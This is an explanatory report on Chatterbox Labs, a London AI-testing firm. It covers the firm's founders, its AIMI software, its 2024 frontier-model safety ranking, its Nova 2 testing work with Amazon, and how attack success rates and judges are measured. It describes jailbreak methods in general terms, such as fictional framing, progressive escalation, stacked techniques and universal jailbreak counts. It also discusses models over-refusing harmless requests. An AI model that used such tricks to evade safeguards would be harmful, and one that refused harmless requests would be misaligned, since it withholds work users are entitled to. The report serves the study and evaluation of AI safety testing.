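# Chatterbox Labs: the AI model testing firm, its founders and its record

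## What was Chatterbox Labs, and who ran it?

Chatterbox Labs was a London software company that tested AI models for faults such as bias, fragility and a tendency to produce harmful text. Its main product, AI Model Insights (AIMI), ran automated tests on a customer's model and reported the results as numbers that managers could use to decide whether to deploy the model. The company dated its founding to 2011 and had a second office in New York. On 16 December 2025, Red Hat, a large open-source software company owned by IBM, announced that it had bought the firm.

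There is a market for this kind of testing because even the developers of a trained AI model usually can't tell by inspecting it what it will do with a new input. The model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules that a person wrote and another programmer could check. So testers feed it inputs and measure what comes out. Chatterbox Labs described its software as "model-agnostic", meaning that it worked on any model, regardless of who had built it or how it was designed.

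At the time of the sale, Danny Coleman was chief executive and Stuart Battersby was chief technology officer. According to his short VentureBeat author profile, *Stuart Battersby, Chatterbox Labs*, Battersby has a PhD in cognitive science from Queen Mary, University of London, and led the scientists and engineers who built AIMI. Red Hat, his new employer, credits him as the inventor on two AI patents in its staff profile, *Stuart Battersby*, but gives no patent numbers, so it is hard to know what they cover. Coleman's public record with the firm begins in 2014 and is on the business side.

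### The founders and their first business

Queen Mary University of London's *Dr Matthew Purver and Dr Stuart Battersby* names Purver and Battersby as the founders, both then members of the university's Interaction, Media and Communication group. Red Hat's press release on the purchase correctly calls Battersby a "co-founder", while its staff profile calls him the "founder".

The official register of UK companies fits this account. Companies House's *Company Overview for CHATTERBOX LABS LTD (07860307)* shows that Battersby and Purver became directors on 28 November 2011, four days after Adam Daykin, a technology transfer manager (someone who helps a university turn research into businesses). Coleman joined the board on 25 February 2014, and neither the university nor Red Hat calls him a founder. The register doesn't show whether he helped informally before he joined.

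Purver and Daykin both left the board on 28 August 2014, leaving Coleman and Battersby as the only directors for almost ten years. Companies House filings from 2019 and 2021 list both as a "person with significant control", which usually means holding more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes. So Coleman was probably a substantial owner as well as the chief executive. Battersby resigned as a director in May 2024 but stayed on as chief technology officer.

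The company began as Chatterbox Analytics, selling tools that showed brands who was driving a discussion on Twitter and whether its mood was good or bad. Queen Mary University of London's *QM entrepreneurs visit Downing Street for high-level technology talks* dates the founding to 2010, a year earlier than most accounts; the two researchers most likely started work that year and registered the company the next. Intel lent them a supercomputer for free, and Battersby said experiments on it had raised the accuracy of their mood detector from 85 to 90 percent, which cuts the errors by a third. In January 2012 the founders joined a small meeting at 10 Downing Street with the science minister, David Willetts, and Intel's chief technology officer. Later that year the firm won one of 16 places, from more than 1,000 applicants, on a start-up programme run by the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica.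 The place came with support worth about £40,000.

Some of the research behind this is public. In *Experimenting with Distant Supervision for Emotion Classification*, Purver and Battersby (2012) tried to train software to recognise six emotions in tweets, using the writers' emoticons and hashtags as labels instead of paying people to label examples by hand. A tweet with a smiley counted as happy, for example, but the researchers removed the smiley so that the software had to learn from the remaining words. Half the tweets in each dataset showed the target emotion, so guessing would score 50 percent. Software trained and tested on tweets labelled by emoticon scored between 75 and 80 percent.

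The paper also reports a harder test, in which software trained on tweets with emoticons was tested on tweets with hashtags, and the other way round. If both kinds of marker stood for the same emotion, the software should recognise the emotion from either. For happiness, sadness and anger it partly did, with scores of 63 to 68 percent. For surprise the scores were 48 and 52 percent, about what guessing would give. Software trained to spot fear also scored 76 percent at spotting surprise, almost as high as the 78 percent of software trained for surprise, so it had evidently learned something vaguer than fear. The same problem, a label that seems to measure one thing but measures another, matters a good deal in AI safety testing, where software has to sort a chatbot's answers into acceptable and unacceptable.

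It isn't clear when the company changed course. Craft's *Chatterbox Labs*, an undated profile on a company-data site, describes a time when the firm sold audience-segmentation software only through partners and gave them the full source code, but the profile isn't strong evidence. By September 2020 the firm was promoting AIMI. Red Hat credits the team with more than a decade of experience in machine learning, which is fair because the team's work classifying tweets counts as machine learning. Its documented record in testing AI models is shorter, about five years at the time of the sale.

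### AIMI for predictive AI

The first version of AIMI tested predictive AI, meaning models that output a score, a class or a forecast, such as a decision on a loan. *Addressing AI Trust, Systemic Bias & Transparency as Business Priorities* (2020), a promotional item that insideBIGDATA ran after Battersby contacted the site, lists five parts, or "pillars", of the software: explain, trace, action, fairness and vulnerabilities. The OECD's *Chatterbox Labs*, the company's entry in an online catalogue of AI tools, lists eight. It omits vulnerabilities and adds robustness, testing, imitation and privacy.

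The catalogue entry gives only the names of the pillars. The table below gives their usual meanings in machine learning, with a lender's model as the example. Fairness, robustness and privacy are standard terms. The meanings for actions, trace, testing and imitation are a best guess, and the firm's own measures may have differed.

| Pillar | What it measures | What a lender might ask |
| --- | --- | --- |
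| Explain | How much each input contributed to an output | Did income or postcode drive this refusal? |
| Actions | Which changes to the inputs would change the output | How much debt must this applicant pay off to get the loan? |
| Fairness | Whether results differ between groups of people | Do men and women get loans at similar rates? |
| Robustness | Whether small changes to the input flip the output | Would £10 more a month in income reverse the decision? |
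| Trace | Which training examples lie behind an output | Which past loans shaped this decision? |
| Testing | How well the model does on data it has not seen | How often was it wrong about last year's borrowers? |
| Imitation | How easily an outsider could copy the model by querying it | Could a rival rebuild the scoring from a few thousand queries? |
| Privacy | Whether outputs reveal the training data | Could someone learn that a particular person once defaulted? |

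A fairness test can compare a model's approval rates for different groups. Suppose a lender's model approves 420 of 600 applications from group A (70 percent) and 200 of 400 from group B (50 percent). The gap is 20 percentage points, and group B's approval rate is 0.71 times group A's. That ratio is below the 0.8 that US regulators have long used as a rough warning line in hiring.

Now suppose the lender also knows that 450 people in group A and 220 in group B would have repaid. The model approved 405 of those in group A (90 percent) and 187 of those in group B (85 percent), so by this measure the gap is only 5 points. Both calculations are correct for the same model. The software can compute either one, but it can't determine which the lender ought to care about. NIST, the US government's standards institute, advises more generally that what to measure depends on the purpose, audience and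 needs of the evaluation.

The company's second product, AI Data Insights (AIDI), checked data before anyone used it to design or build a model. In an interview for *AI model bias can damage trust more than you may know*, by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, Battersby said the company started with the data because the risk of bias often "comes down to the training data". Deloitte's broader claim that a model is not biased in itself, and that only its data makes it so, seems too strong. For example, a lender with perfectly accurate records can still build an unfair model by predicting how profitable a customer will be instead of whether the customer will repay, and checking the data would not catch that.

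The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the catalogue, but its entry on AIMI is not an endorsement. The company refers to itself there as "we", calls AIMI "market leading" and states that current AI regulations are "baked into the platform", without saying which ones. Clients could see the source code because the company held that a business must be able to explain to a regulator how an algorithm works. The public could not see the code. The company also stated that the software did not store data.

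### Generative AI and the basic terms of testing

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to test than a model that makes yes-or-no loan decisions, because there are countless possible answers and many ways for one to be bad. Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the risks of such systems, including made-up facts, toxic language and stereotypes, and argued that these problems are absent in traditional models, or milder and easier to fix. Chatterbox Labs responded to the new technology with a second version of its software, AIMI for generative AI. It tested large language models, the kind behind chatbots, for leaks of private data and weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

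One such weakness is the jailbreak, which Red Hat's *AI trust through open collaboration* describes as an attempt by a user to manipulate a model into bypassing its safety guidelines. For instance, a model might refuse a plain request for a scam email but write one when the user asks for it as part of a scene in a novel.

A guardrail is a control meant to stop harmful requests or answers. It can be behaviour trained into the model or a separate filter that reads each prompt and reply. Chatterbox Labs sold guardrails as well as tests, but Red Hat has described the guardrails in two ways. In its Q&A about the purchase, Red Hat says they monitor prompts and outputs in real time. In the press release, it says they find and fix bad prompts before the model goes into use, which sounds more like testing.

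Testers usually summarize results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial prompts that draw a forbidden response, so a lower rate is safer. If a tester sends 200 such prompts and 30 work, the ASR is 15 percent.

The ASR depends heavily on how the tester counts. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has a 5 percent chance of working, independently of the others. With one try per request, the expected ASR is 5 percent. If the tester makes ten tries and counts the request as a success when any of them works, the expected ASR is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The model is equally safe in both tests, but the second tester was more persistent, as a real attacker might be. An ASR therefore means little without the number of tries, and two ASRs are comparable only if the testers used similar prompts and rules.

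Testers also have to decide which responses count as forbidden. People are too slow to read many thousands of answers, so testers use a judge, an automated classifier that marks each response as a violation or not. Judges make mistakes, which can distort the ASR. Suppose the 200 prompts from before produce 30 real violations and 170 acceptable answers. If the judge correctly flags 27 of the 30 and wrongly flags 17 of the 170, it counts 44 violations, giving an ASR of 22 percent instead of the true 15. The judge labels 90 percent of the responses correctly but still overstates the ASR by almost half. Purver and Battersby had much the same problem with hashtags, and the remedy is similar. Testers can compare the automatic labels with another source, ideally human readers.

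A low ASR is also not enough to make a model good, because a model that refused every request would score zero and be useless. Testers call the milder form of this over-refusal, which means turning down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In Red Hat's example, a model should decline to give instructions for illegal weapons but still answer academic questions about chemistry.

### Customers and government work

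Apart from later work with Amazon on its Nova models, the best-documented commercial deal was with Deloitte. In March 2021, Deloitte (2021) announced an "exclusive collaboration" to sell a Deloitte-branded product built on AIMI, called Model Insights for Trustworthy AI. From April, clients would be able to use it to monitor their models and look for biases and vulnerabilities. Coleman spoke for Chatterbox Labs in the announcement. The deal is good evidence that a large consulting firm thought the software worth putting its name on. But the announcement came before the launch, so we can't tell from it how many clients bought the product or whether it found problems in their models.

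According to the same announcement, Gartner, a research company that advises businesses on technology, named Chatterbox Labs a 2020 "Cool Vendor" in enterprise AI governance. The designation shows interest from analysts, which is useful for a small company, but it is not a test of the product.

There is less evidence of government work. Red Hat wrote in its press release that "global independent think tanks and policymakers" had praised the firm's experience in measuring AI risk, but it named none of them. Limited searches found no contract, listing or response from Chatterbox Labs in the UK's G-Cloud catalogue, through which public bodies buy cloud software, in US defence contracting, or in UK and NIST consultations. Those searches did not cover the list of respondents to the UK government's white paper on AI, and they could have missed work done through a partner. Deloitte has government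 clients, and a department using Deloitte's version of AIMI would have had its contract with Deloitte.

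## What did its published tests of frontier models find?

Chatterbox Labs published its main results on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in a December 2024 press release, *Anthropic & Amazon lead the way in AI safety for frontier models*. Over many months, the firm had used AIMI to test leading models on eight categories of harm: fraud, hate speech, illegal activity, misinformation, security and malware, self-harm, explicit content and physical violence. Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's newly released Nova did best, while every other model failed in all eight categories. Battersby said that in some categories the tests had detected no harmful responses from Claude or Nova.

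The headline makes the two leaders' results look slightly better than they were. If only some categories were free of harmful responses, Claude and Nova presumably gave at least one in each of the others. The firm didn't say which categories had no harmful responses, or how many.

The release links to a full table on the company's website but includes none of the scores, and limited searches found no later results. Chatterbox Labs named only Claude and Nova, without version numbers. Versions matter because Anthropic alone released several Claude models in 2024, and over "many months" the firm could have tested one developer's spring model against another's winter one. It also left out the number of prompts, the pass mark and how it judged the responses.

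It is also unclear what failed. The firm blamed guardrails "in the models and/or deployments", but the difference matters to a buyer. A company that runs a model on its own servers gets the behaviour trained into the model, but not necessarily the filters the developer adds to its own service.

The firm called its testing independent. Amazon later worked with it on Nova 2, and *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, mentions an earlier Chatterbox assessment that had shown Nova's strength. This isn't evidence that Amazon influenced the 2024 results, but it makes the missing details more important, because outsiders can't check the ranking without them.

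### What a strict pass mark can show

Battersby's wording suggests that a model passed a category only if the tests detected no harmful response in that category, but the firm didn't confirm this.

If a model gives a harmful response to a share *p* of prompts, and one harmful response fails the test, its chance of failing a test of *n* independent prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula applies to repeated tries at one request.

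| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of failing with 100 prompts | With 300 prompts | With 1,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 5% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 50% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With 1,000 prompts, a model that fails on one in 200 almost always gets the same mark as a model that fails on half of them. A model with a 0.5 percent failure rate in all eight categories would fail every category about 95 percent of the time if each had 1,000 prompts, but less than once in 1,000 tests if each had 100. The other models, which failed every category, could therefore be terrible or fairly good, and the result doesn't establish the firm's conclusion that their guardrails were "easily evaded".

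This problem matters in practice because good models now have rates in the low single digits. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, in a zero-tolerance test of 300 independent attempts, Astra would fail about 99 percent of the time and Neon practically always, so the results would not show the fourfold difference between them.

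If a model answers none of 300 harmful test prompts, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 1 percent. A model with a 1 percent failure rate would pass all 300 about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If people sent 10,000 harmful requests a day to a model that passed, it could still answer as many as 100 of them.

Even that assumes 300 separate trials. Dupuy and colleagues describe AIMI as modifying a prompt step by step until the model complies or the software runs out of variations. If the 300 prompts were 30 requests in ten versions each, and all versions of a request succeeded or failed together, there would be only 30 separate trials and the upper limit would be nearly 10 percent.

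A zero-tolerance test becomes even stricter if its judge wrongly flags acceptable responses. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the acceptable ones. Under a zero-tolerance rule, a judge with that error rate would fail a flawless model on 90 percent of 100-prompt tests. The rate would probably be lower for a model that refuses plainly, since the same judge made no such mistakes on 100 responses from Claude Opus 4.7. Still, a zero-tolerance tester needs people to check every flagged response, and Chatterbox Labs didn't say whether anyone did.

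There is still a reasonable argument for strictness. Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one jailbreak. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can stop after one good answer and post the prompt online for others to copy. An attacker would need 200 tries on average to break a model with a 0.5 percent rate, and 20 to break one with a 5 percent rate. At ten cents a try, breaking the safer model would cost $20 instead of $2, which is hardly a barrier.

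This argument is strong for weapons but weaker for several of the firm's other categories. Hate speech and misinformation do most of their damage in large volumes, so a model that produces them once in 200 tries is much less useful to a propagandist than one that produces them half the time. Readers can't tell from a fail how often a model produced harmful content. If the firm published the rate, they could, and those who want zero tolerance could still fail any model with a rate above zero.

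A rule that counts only harmful responses also does not measure over-refusal, and Chatterbox Labs reported nothing about harmless requests. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

### How AILuminate graded models of the same period

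AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry non-profit MLCommons, shows how much a tester can disclose. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the benchmark's 12 hazard categories and its grading formula. A system's score is the percentage of its responses that break the benchmark's rules. For most grades, MLCommons divides this by a reference score, which is the worse of the scores from the two safest open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

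The last column below shows what the grades would mean if the reference broke the rules in 2 percent of its responses, a made-up figure.

| Grade | Rule | With a reference score of 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of responses break the rules | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 1% to 3% |
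| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 6% or more |

A model that gave bad answers to 0.5 percent of prompts would get Very Good here, and one that gave bad answers to half would get Poor. MLCommons has 12,000 private prompts for the official English test, so a system with the top grade, Excellent, could still give up to 12 bad answers.

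No system managed that. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* covers 15 systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two models from Google and Microsoft got Very Good. Eight systems got Good, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two got Fair and one got Poor. These grades support Chatterbox Labs' high ranking of Claude, but not the impression that all models from companies other than Anthropic and Amazon were equally bad. The benchmark includes no Amazon model, so it can't confirm the result for Nova.

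On the same list, Mistral Large was rated Fair by itself and Good with a filter on its output, so a model's rating can depend on whether the tester includes the filters around it.

But the two tests were not equally hard. AILuminate's prompts are single messages that represent people with little or moderate knowledge of how to misuse a chatbot. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get unsafe answers substantially more often. In an early study for the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its prompts from 8 to 78 percent in fewer than five rounds of improvement. So a model could be rated Good by MLCommons and still fail badly against AIMI's escalating prompts without either tester having made a mistake. MLCommons has since developed a jailbreak benchmark that reports how far a system's share of acceptable answers drops under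 attack. A fall from 97 to 80 percent, for example, would be a gap of 17 points.

AILuminate also keeps its official prompts private, and MLCommons does not reveal how it combines its judges' verdicts, because developers could use that knowledge to get a perfect score. The judges flag many acceptable answers as unsafe, and the resulting uncertainty can span more than one grade. Chatterbox Labs had a similarly good reason to keep its prompts private, but it could have published the number of prompts, the pass mark and the judge's error rate without helping anyone to cheat.

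### How safeguards compare in 2026

The 2024 results are out of date because developers have replaced the models many times since. A leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, from the research non-profit FAR.AI, gives a more recent comparison, based on tests from July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester put together another 500. The attacks were meant to get models to answer 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

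Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack that worked on at least 75 percent, or 54 of the 72, counted as a "universal jailbreak" for that area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
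| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The gap is far too large to result from the judge's errors. The judge missed about 24 percent of the jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are, if anything, too low.

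Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have given some harmful answers and still scored zero. Under FAR.AI's rule, which is more lenient than the one Chatterbox Labs appears to use, an attack that worked on half the requests in an area would not count, although a person with one request would have an even chance of an answer. The $14,000 figure is based on the same reasoning as the 300-prompt example, since finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 attacks is consistent with a rate of up to about three per 1,000. The figure also applies only to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more but can work better against well-defended models.

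The lower prices are also rough. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists Grok 4.5's price for cyber threats as $24, an average over all the jailbreaks found. The technical report gives a second estimate of $206, for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak. The post also wrongly describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area. That total includes attacks that worked in only one area, and the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The order of the models was the same under every method of estimating cost.

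Claude's strong performance in 2024 has therefore held up, and OpenAI's model did equally well on FAR.AI's measure. Google still did worse than OpenAI in Gray Swan's November tests of newer models, with break rates for biological weapons of 6.2 percent for Google and 2.9 percent for OpenAI.

Cisco (2026) tested models from Amazon, which FAR.AI had left out, and from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in conversations of several messages, at 7.89 percent. This mildly supports Chatterbox Labs' high ranking of Amazon, though Cisco tested a later model.

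For everyday harms, which are closer to the firm's original eight categories, the best recent comparison is the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026). Researchers at McGill University tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI on harms listed in a Canadian online safety bill. The products gave the harmful content in full in 35 percent of 420 attacks, each a conversation of several messages. The rate was 2 percent for Claude, 62 percent for Gemini and 67 percent for Google's consumer website. It was 5 percent for Meta AI, which has a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the model.

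## What did the work with Amazon on Nova 2 show?

Chatterbox Labs also tested Nova 2, Amazon's second generation of Nova models, while Amazon was still training it. The work is good evidence that an outside firm can test a model repeatedly during training without giving the developer its test prompts. It is much weaker evidence that the testing made Nova 2 safer, because Amazon was also using several other safety measures and the published accounts don't separate their effects from those of the testing.

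Amazon introduced Nova 2, a family of four models (Lite, Pro, Omni and Sonic), on 2 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS expands Nova foundation models, adds multimodal support* (2025). Christophe Dupuy and Rahul Gupta of Amazon and Battersby and Coleman of Chatterbox Labs wrote the two accounts of the testing, a paper and a poster. The paper by Dupuy and colleagues reads like an unfinished draft. It has no numerical results, one finding breaks off in mid-sentence, and another has a leftover drafting note about whether there is an example. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, the poster by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, fills both gaps and adds charts.

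### How the testing worked

Outside testers usually get a model when it is finished or nearly finished, which leaves little time to fix the problems they find. A developer may be unwilling or unable to send the model to another company any earlier. Chatterbox Labs avoided this obstacle by installing AIMI inside Amazon's network.

Each round of testing began when Amazon's training team produced a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model. A separate testing team, with members from both companies, ran AIMI on it and discussed the results at "bi-weekly" meetings (probably every two weeks). The testers then gave the training team high-level findings, such as the model's overall performance and the kinds of jailbreak that had worked. The training team tried to fix the weaknesses, and the testers ran AIMI again on the next version.

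Nobody at Amazon, including its staff on the testing team, was supposed to see the test prompts, because that could lead to overfitting, where a model learns to refuse particular sentences rather than the kind of request behind them. If AIMI sent a model 100 harmful prompts and 20 of them worked, engineers who had those 20 could train the model to refuse them. Its attack success rate (ASR) on the same test would fall to zero, but it might still fail nearly 20 times on 100 new prompts. Overfitting can also happen by accident if test prompts get into the training data.

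The training team learned which techniques worked, so it could write its own examples of them and train the model on those. That is a legitimate way to improve a model, and the hidden prompts would test whether the improvement carried over to new wordings, but not whether the model could resist techniques that AIMI didn't include. Keeping the prompts secret also depended partly on trust, because AIMI sent them to Amazon's model over Amazon's network.

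Even hidden prompts become a less reliable test if a team uses them to choose between many versions of a model. If ten versions all had a true ASR of 5 percent, and each faced 1,000 prompts with independent results, the lowest measured ASR would typically be about 4 percent by chance. A team that picked that version would seem to have made progress when it had made none. The usual remedy is to check the chosen version on different prompts. Amazon had separate internal test sets, and Dupuy and colleagues report that Nova 2 improved on those too.

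### Progressive escalation

AIMI's main method of attack was progressive escalation, which means repeatedly altering a refused prompt until the model complies or the variations run out. The software can also combine techniques, for example by putting a request into a fictional scene and then translating the result into another language.

Ten attack techniques make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, far more than most people would want to write and test by hand. Amazon had already used combinations in its safety work on the first Nova models. *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* describes more than 300 attack techniques that the company tested singly and in various combinations. Three hundred techniques make 44,850 pairs. Chatterbox Labs added a separate collection of attacks that Amazon's engineers had not written.

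The poster compares one checkpoint's results on several techniques used individually with its results when AIMI stacked them. Stacking can raise the ASR, but it may not, because the model may fail to understand a request under several layers of disguise, or the disguise may make the prompt look suspicious.

Escalation is better for finding weaknesses than for measuring progress, because the number and kind of attempts depend on how the model responds. Giving every version the same prompts makes comparisons simpler, and the paper mentions an initial fixed set for comparing models.

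Dupuy and colleagues overstate the result when they write that escalation "guaranteed" that better test results meant better robustness in the real world. An attacker can invent variations that AIMI doesn't have. Red Hat later made the more modest claim that the method gave "stronger evidence" of real improvement, and added that no testing can guarantee safety in every use.

### Safety did not rise steadily with capability

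The poster plots the ASR on one AIMI test against the model's score on SWE-Bench, which measures how well a model fixes real software problems. The model became safer overall as training went on, but an intermediate checkpoint, v2, had a slightly lower ASR than a later one.

A slight difference could be due to chance. If two versions each had a true ASR of 5 percent and were each tested on 1,000 prompts, their measured rates would differ by a percentage point or more about a third of the time. The poster's text gives neither the number of prompts nor a margin of error, so this comparison is weak evidence of a real reversal.

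Still, there is good reason to expect reversals. Dupuy and colleagues explain that more safety data did not always improve defence proportionally, partly because the team also added borderline examples to limit over-refusal. Such examples can make a model slightly more willing to answer harmful questions as well as harmless ones.

So v2 was not necessarily the better model. One version might fail against 2 percent of jailbreaks and refuse 15 percent of harmless borderline questions, while a later one fails against 3 percent and refuses only 4 percent. Most customers would prefer the later version despite its higher ASR. According to *Building trust into AI*, an article about Amazon's safety staff, Amazon also tests for excessive refusal and looks for the checkpoint with the best overall performance. Neither account of the AIMI work gives refusal rates for harmless questions, so it's hard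 to say whether the rise in ASR after v2 was an acceptable trade-off.

An earlier test of Amazon's models gives stronger evidence for the general point. PRISM Eval counted how many increasingly sophisticated attempts it needed, on average, to get a harmful answer. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety* gives the figure as 52 for Nova Pro but 43 for Nova Premier, the more capable model. Anthropic's models showed a much larger drop, from 37.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 9.9 for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company that switches to a more capable model therefore can't assume it is safer.

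### Similar averages, different weak points

The two latest model versions on the poster had similar average ASRs, but different techniques worked against each. The invented figures below show how much an average can leave out. The last two rows assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASR for technique 1 | 10% | 1% |
| ASR for technique 2 | 10% | 2% |
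| ASR for technique 3 | 10% | 27% |
| Average ASR | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of success after trying each technique once | 27% | 29% |
| Chance of success after trying the best technique three times | 27% | 61% |

The two versions are about equally safe against someone who tries techniques at random, but version B is much worse against someone who has read online that technique 3 works. However, B may be easier to improve, because the training team knows where to concentrate. If the team cut the ASR for technique 3 to 3 percent without affecting the others, the average would fall from 10 to 2 percent. This is a good reason to give developers results for each technique, as the testing team apparently did, as well as an overall score.

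### The judge needed updating too

As Nova 2 changed, AIMI's judge, the classifier that flags harmful answers, began to have trouble with certain kinds of answer, and the testers updated it to keep its accuracy above 95 percent. Dupuy and colleagues don't describe those answers. Perhaps a more capable model refuses less bluntly, for example by discussing a dangerous subject at length but leaving out the dangerous details.

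An accuracy of 95 percent is rather low for a judge measuring a safe model. If 20 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful, its true ASR is 2 percent. A judge that misclassifies 5 percent of harmful answers and 5 percent of acceptable ones will catch 19 of the 20 harmful answers, but it will also flag 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. The measured ASR is then 68 out of 1,000, or 6.8 percent, and most of the apparent failures are the judge's mistakes.

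The same errors make improvements look smaller than they are. With this judge, a model with a true ASR of 4 percent would score 8.6 percent. If the training team halved the true rate to 2 percent, the measured rate would fall only to 6.8 percent, a drop of about a fifth.

Changing the judge halfway through can also change a model's score when the model itself stays the same. If an update cut both of the judge's error rates from 5 to 3 percent, the score of a model with a true ASR of 2 percent would fall from 6.8 to 4.9 percent. To compare versions fairly, the testers would have to run the new judge on the old answers too. They may have done so, but neither account mentions it.

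Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a judge when harmful answers are rare. In the example above, a judge that approved everything would be 98 percent accurate but would catch no harmful answers. A reader needs to know how often the judge misses harmful answers and how often it flags acceptable ones. FAR.AI published both figures for the judge behind its leaderboard.

### How much safer did the testing make Nova 2?

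Dupuy and colleagues acknowledge that AIMI did not produce all of the gains on Amazon's internal tests. *Amazon Nova 2*, the company's technical report on the models, describes much other safety work, including internal benchmarks, an upgraded system for automated attacks and outside specialists who tried to break the models by hand. Findings from at least five other companies could have led to the same improvements.

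The most direct way to measure AIMI's contribution would have been to train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with AIMI's findings and one without, but this would be expensive for a large model. A cheaper way would have been to tell the training team about only half of the techniques that worked. If the ASR had then fallen much further for those techniques than for the rest, the feedback would probably have been the reason. Neither account describes either comparison.

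Nova 2 Lite's low ASR in Cisco's later tests suggests that Amazon's safety work as a whole was effective, but it can't show which part was responsible. AIMI's part was also fairly narrow. Red Hat stresses that the testing covered only jailbreaks and the refusal of forbidden requests, and was one component of a broader programme.

Amazon could have published figures without revealing any prompts. It had done so for Nova Premier, when PRISM Eval also kept its prompts from the developers. In a second test of that model, the security company ActiveFence flagged 12.0 percent of its responses, compared with 20.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.4 percent for GPT-4.1. Those results put Amazon first, and a company has less reason to publish the failures of its own unfinished models.

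### Was Chatterbox Labs independent?

Dupuy and colleagues call AIMI's assessment independent and the resulting evaluation "unbiased". Withholding the prompts partly supports these claims, since it made it harder for Amazon to train its models to pass the test, but it doesn't protect against other kinds of bias. People at the two companies worked together on the results and then wrote the only detailed accounts of them. Chatterbox Labs also had an interest in keeping a large and prestigious client. Amazon was probably paying for the software, although neither account gives the terms.

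The poster also seems to have had a friendly audience. It names the Trusted AI Symposium, apparently the invitation-only meeting in New York in January 2026. Amazon's *Trusted AI Symposium 2026* lists the team behind Nova as the host. By then Red Hat owned Chatterbox Labs. To their credit, the four authors still included some unflattering details, such as the earlier checkpoint's lower ASR and the limits on what could be attributed to AIMI.

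The technical report on Nova 2 is more misleading. It lists Chatterbox Labs among five outside companies that assessed the models' guardrails, but gives none of the firm's results. It also doesn't mention that the firm helped Amazon improve the models during training, so a reader would reasonably assume that Chatterbox Labs had only checked Amazon's work from outside.

The collaboration probably began after the December 2024 ranking, which put Nova near the top. If it had begun earlier, it would also cast doubt on that ranking. Dupuy and colleagues place it after the firm's first assessment of Nova, during the training of Nova 2. Amazon (2025) did not list Chatterbox Labs among the outside testers of Nova Premier that it named in April 2025, but this is only modest evidence because the list may have been incomplete. By October, Chatterbox Labs was advertising in its *New product release*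 (2025) that developers of foundation models used its software, without naming any.

The ranking came out on 12 December 2024, nine days after Amazon announced the first Nova models. Automated software could easily test a few models in that time, so the firm wouldn't have needed early access from Amazon. A small company that hopes to sell to AI developers has a reason to flatter them even before it has a contract. But Chatterbox Labs failed the models of every developer except Amazon and Anthropic, which makes flattery a less likely explanation.

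## What do Coleman and Battersby say AI safety assurance requires?

In a June 2025 interview with The Register, a technology news site, Coleman and Battersby argued that a business should define what is safe for its particular use of an AI system and gather its own evidence that the system meets that standard. They advised businesses to distrust assurances from companies that sell models or guardrails, and to test continuously, including after a system goes into use. They also argued that guardrails should be one layer of protection among several, and that testing can save money by showing when a smaller, cheaper model is safe enough.

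*AI pilot limbo*, the research firm EMARKETER's summary of the interview, attributes the advice on testing to the company and a claim about slow adoption to Coleman. Battersby later argued for repeated, use-specific testing in an August 2026 Red Hat article he wrote with his colleague Alessandro Beltramo.

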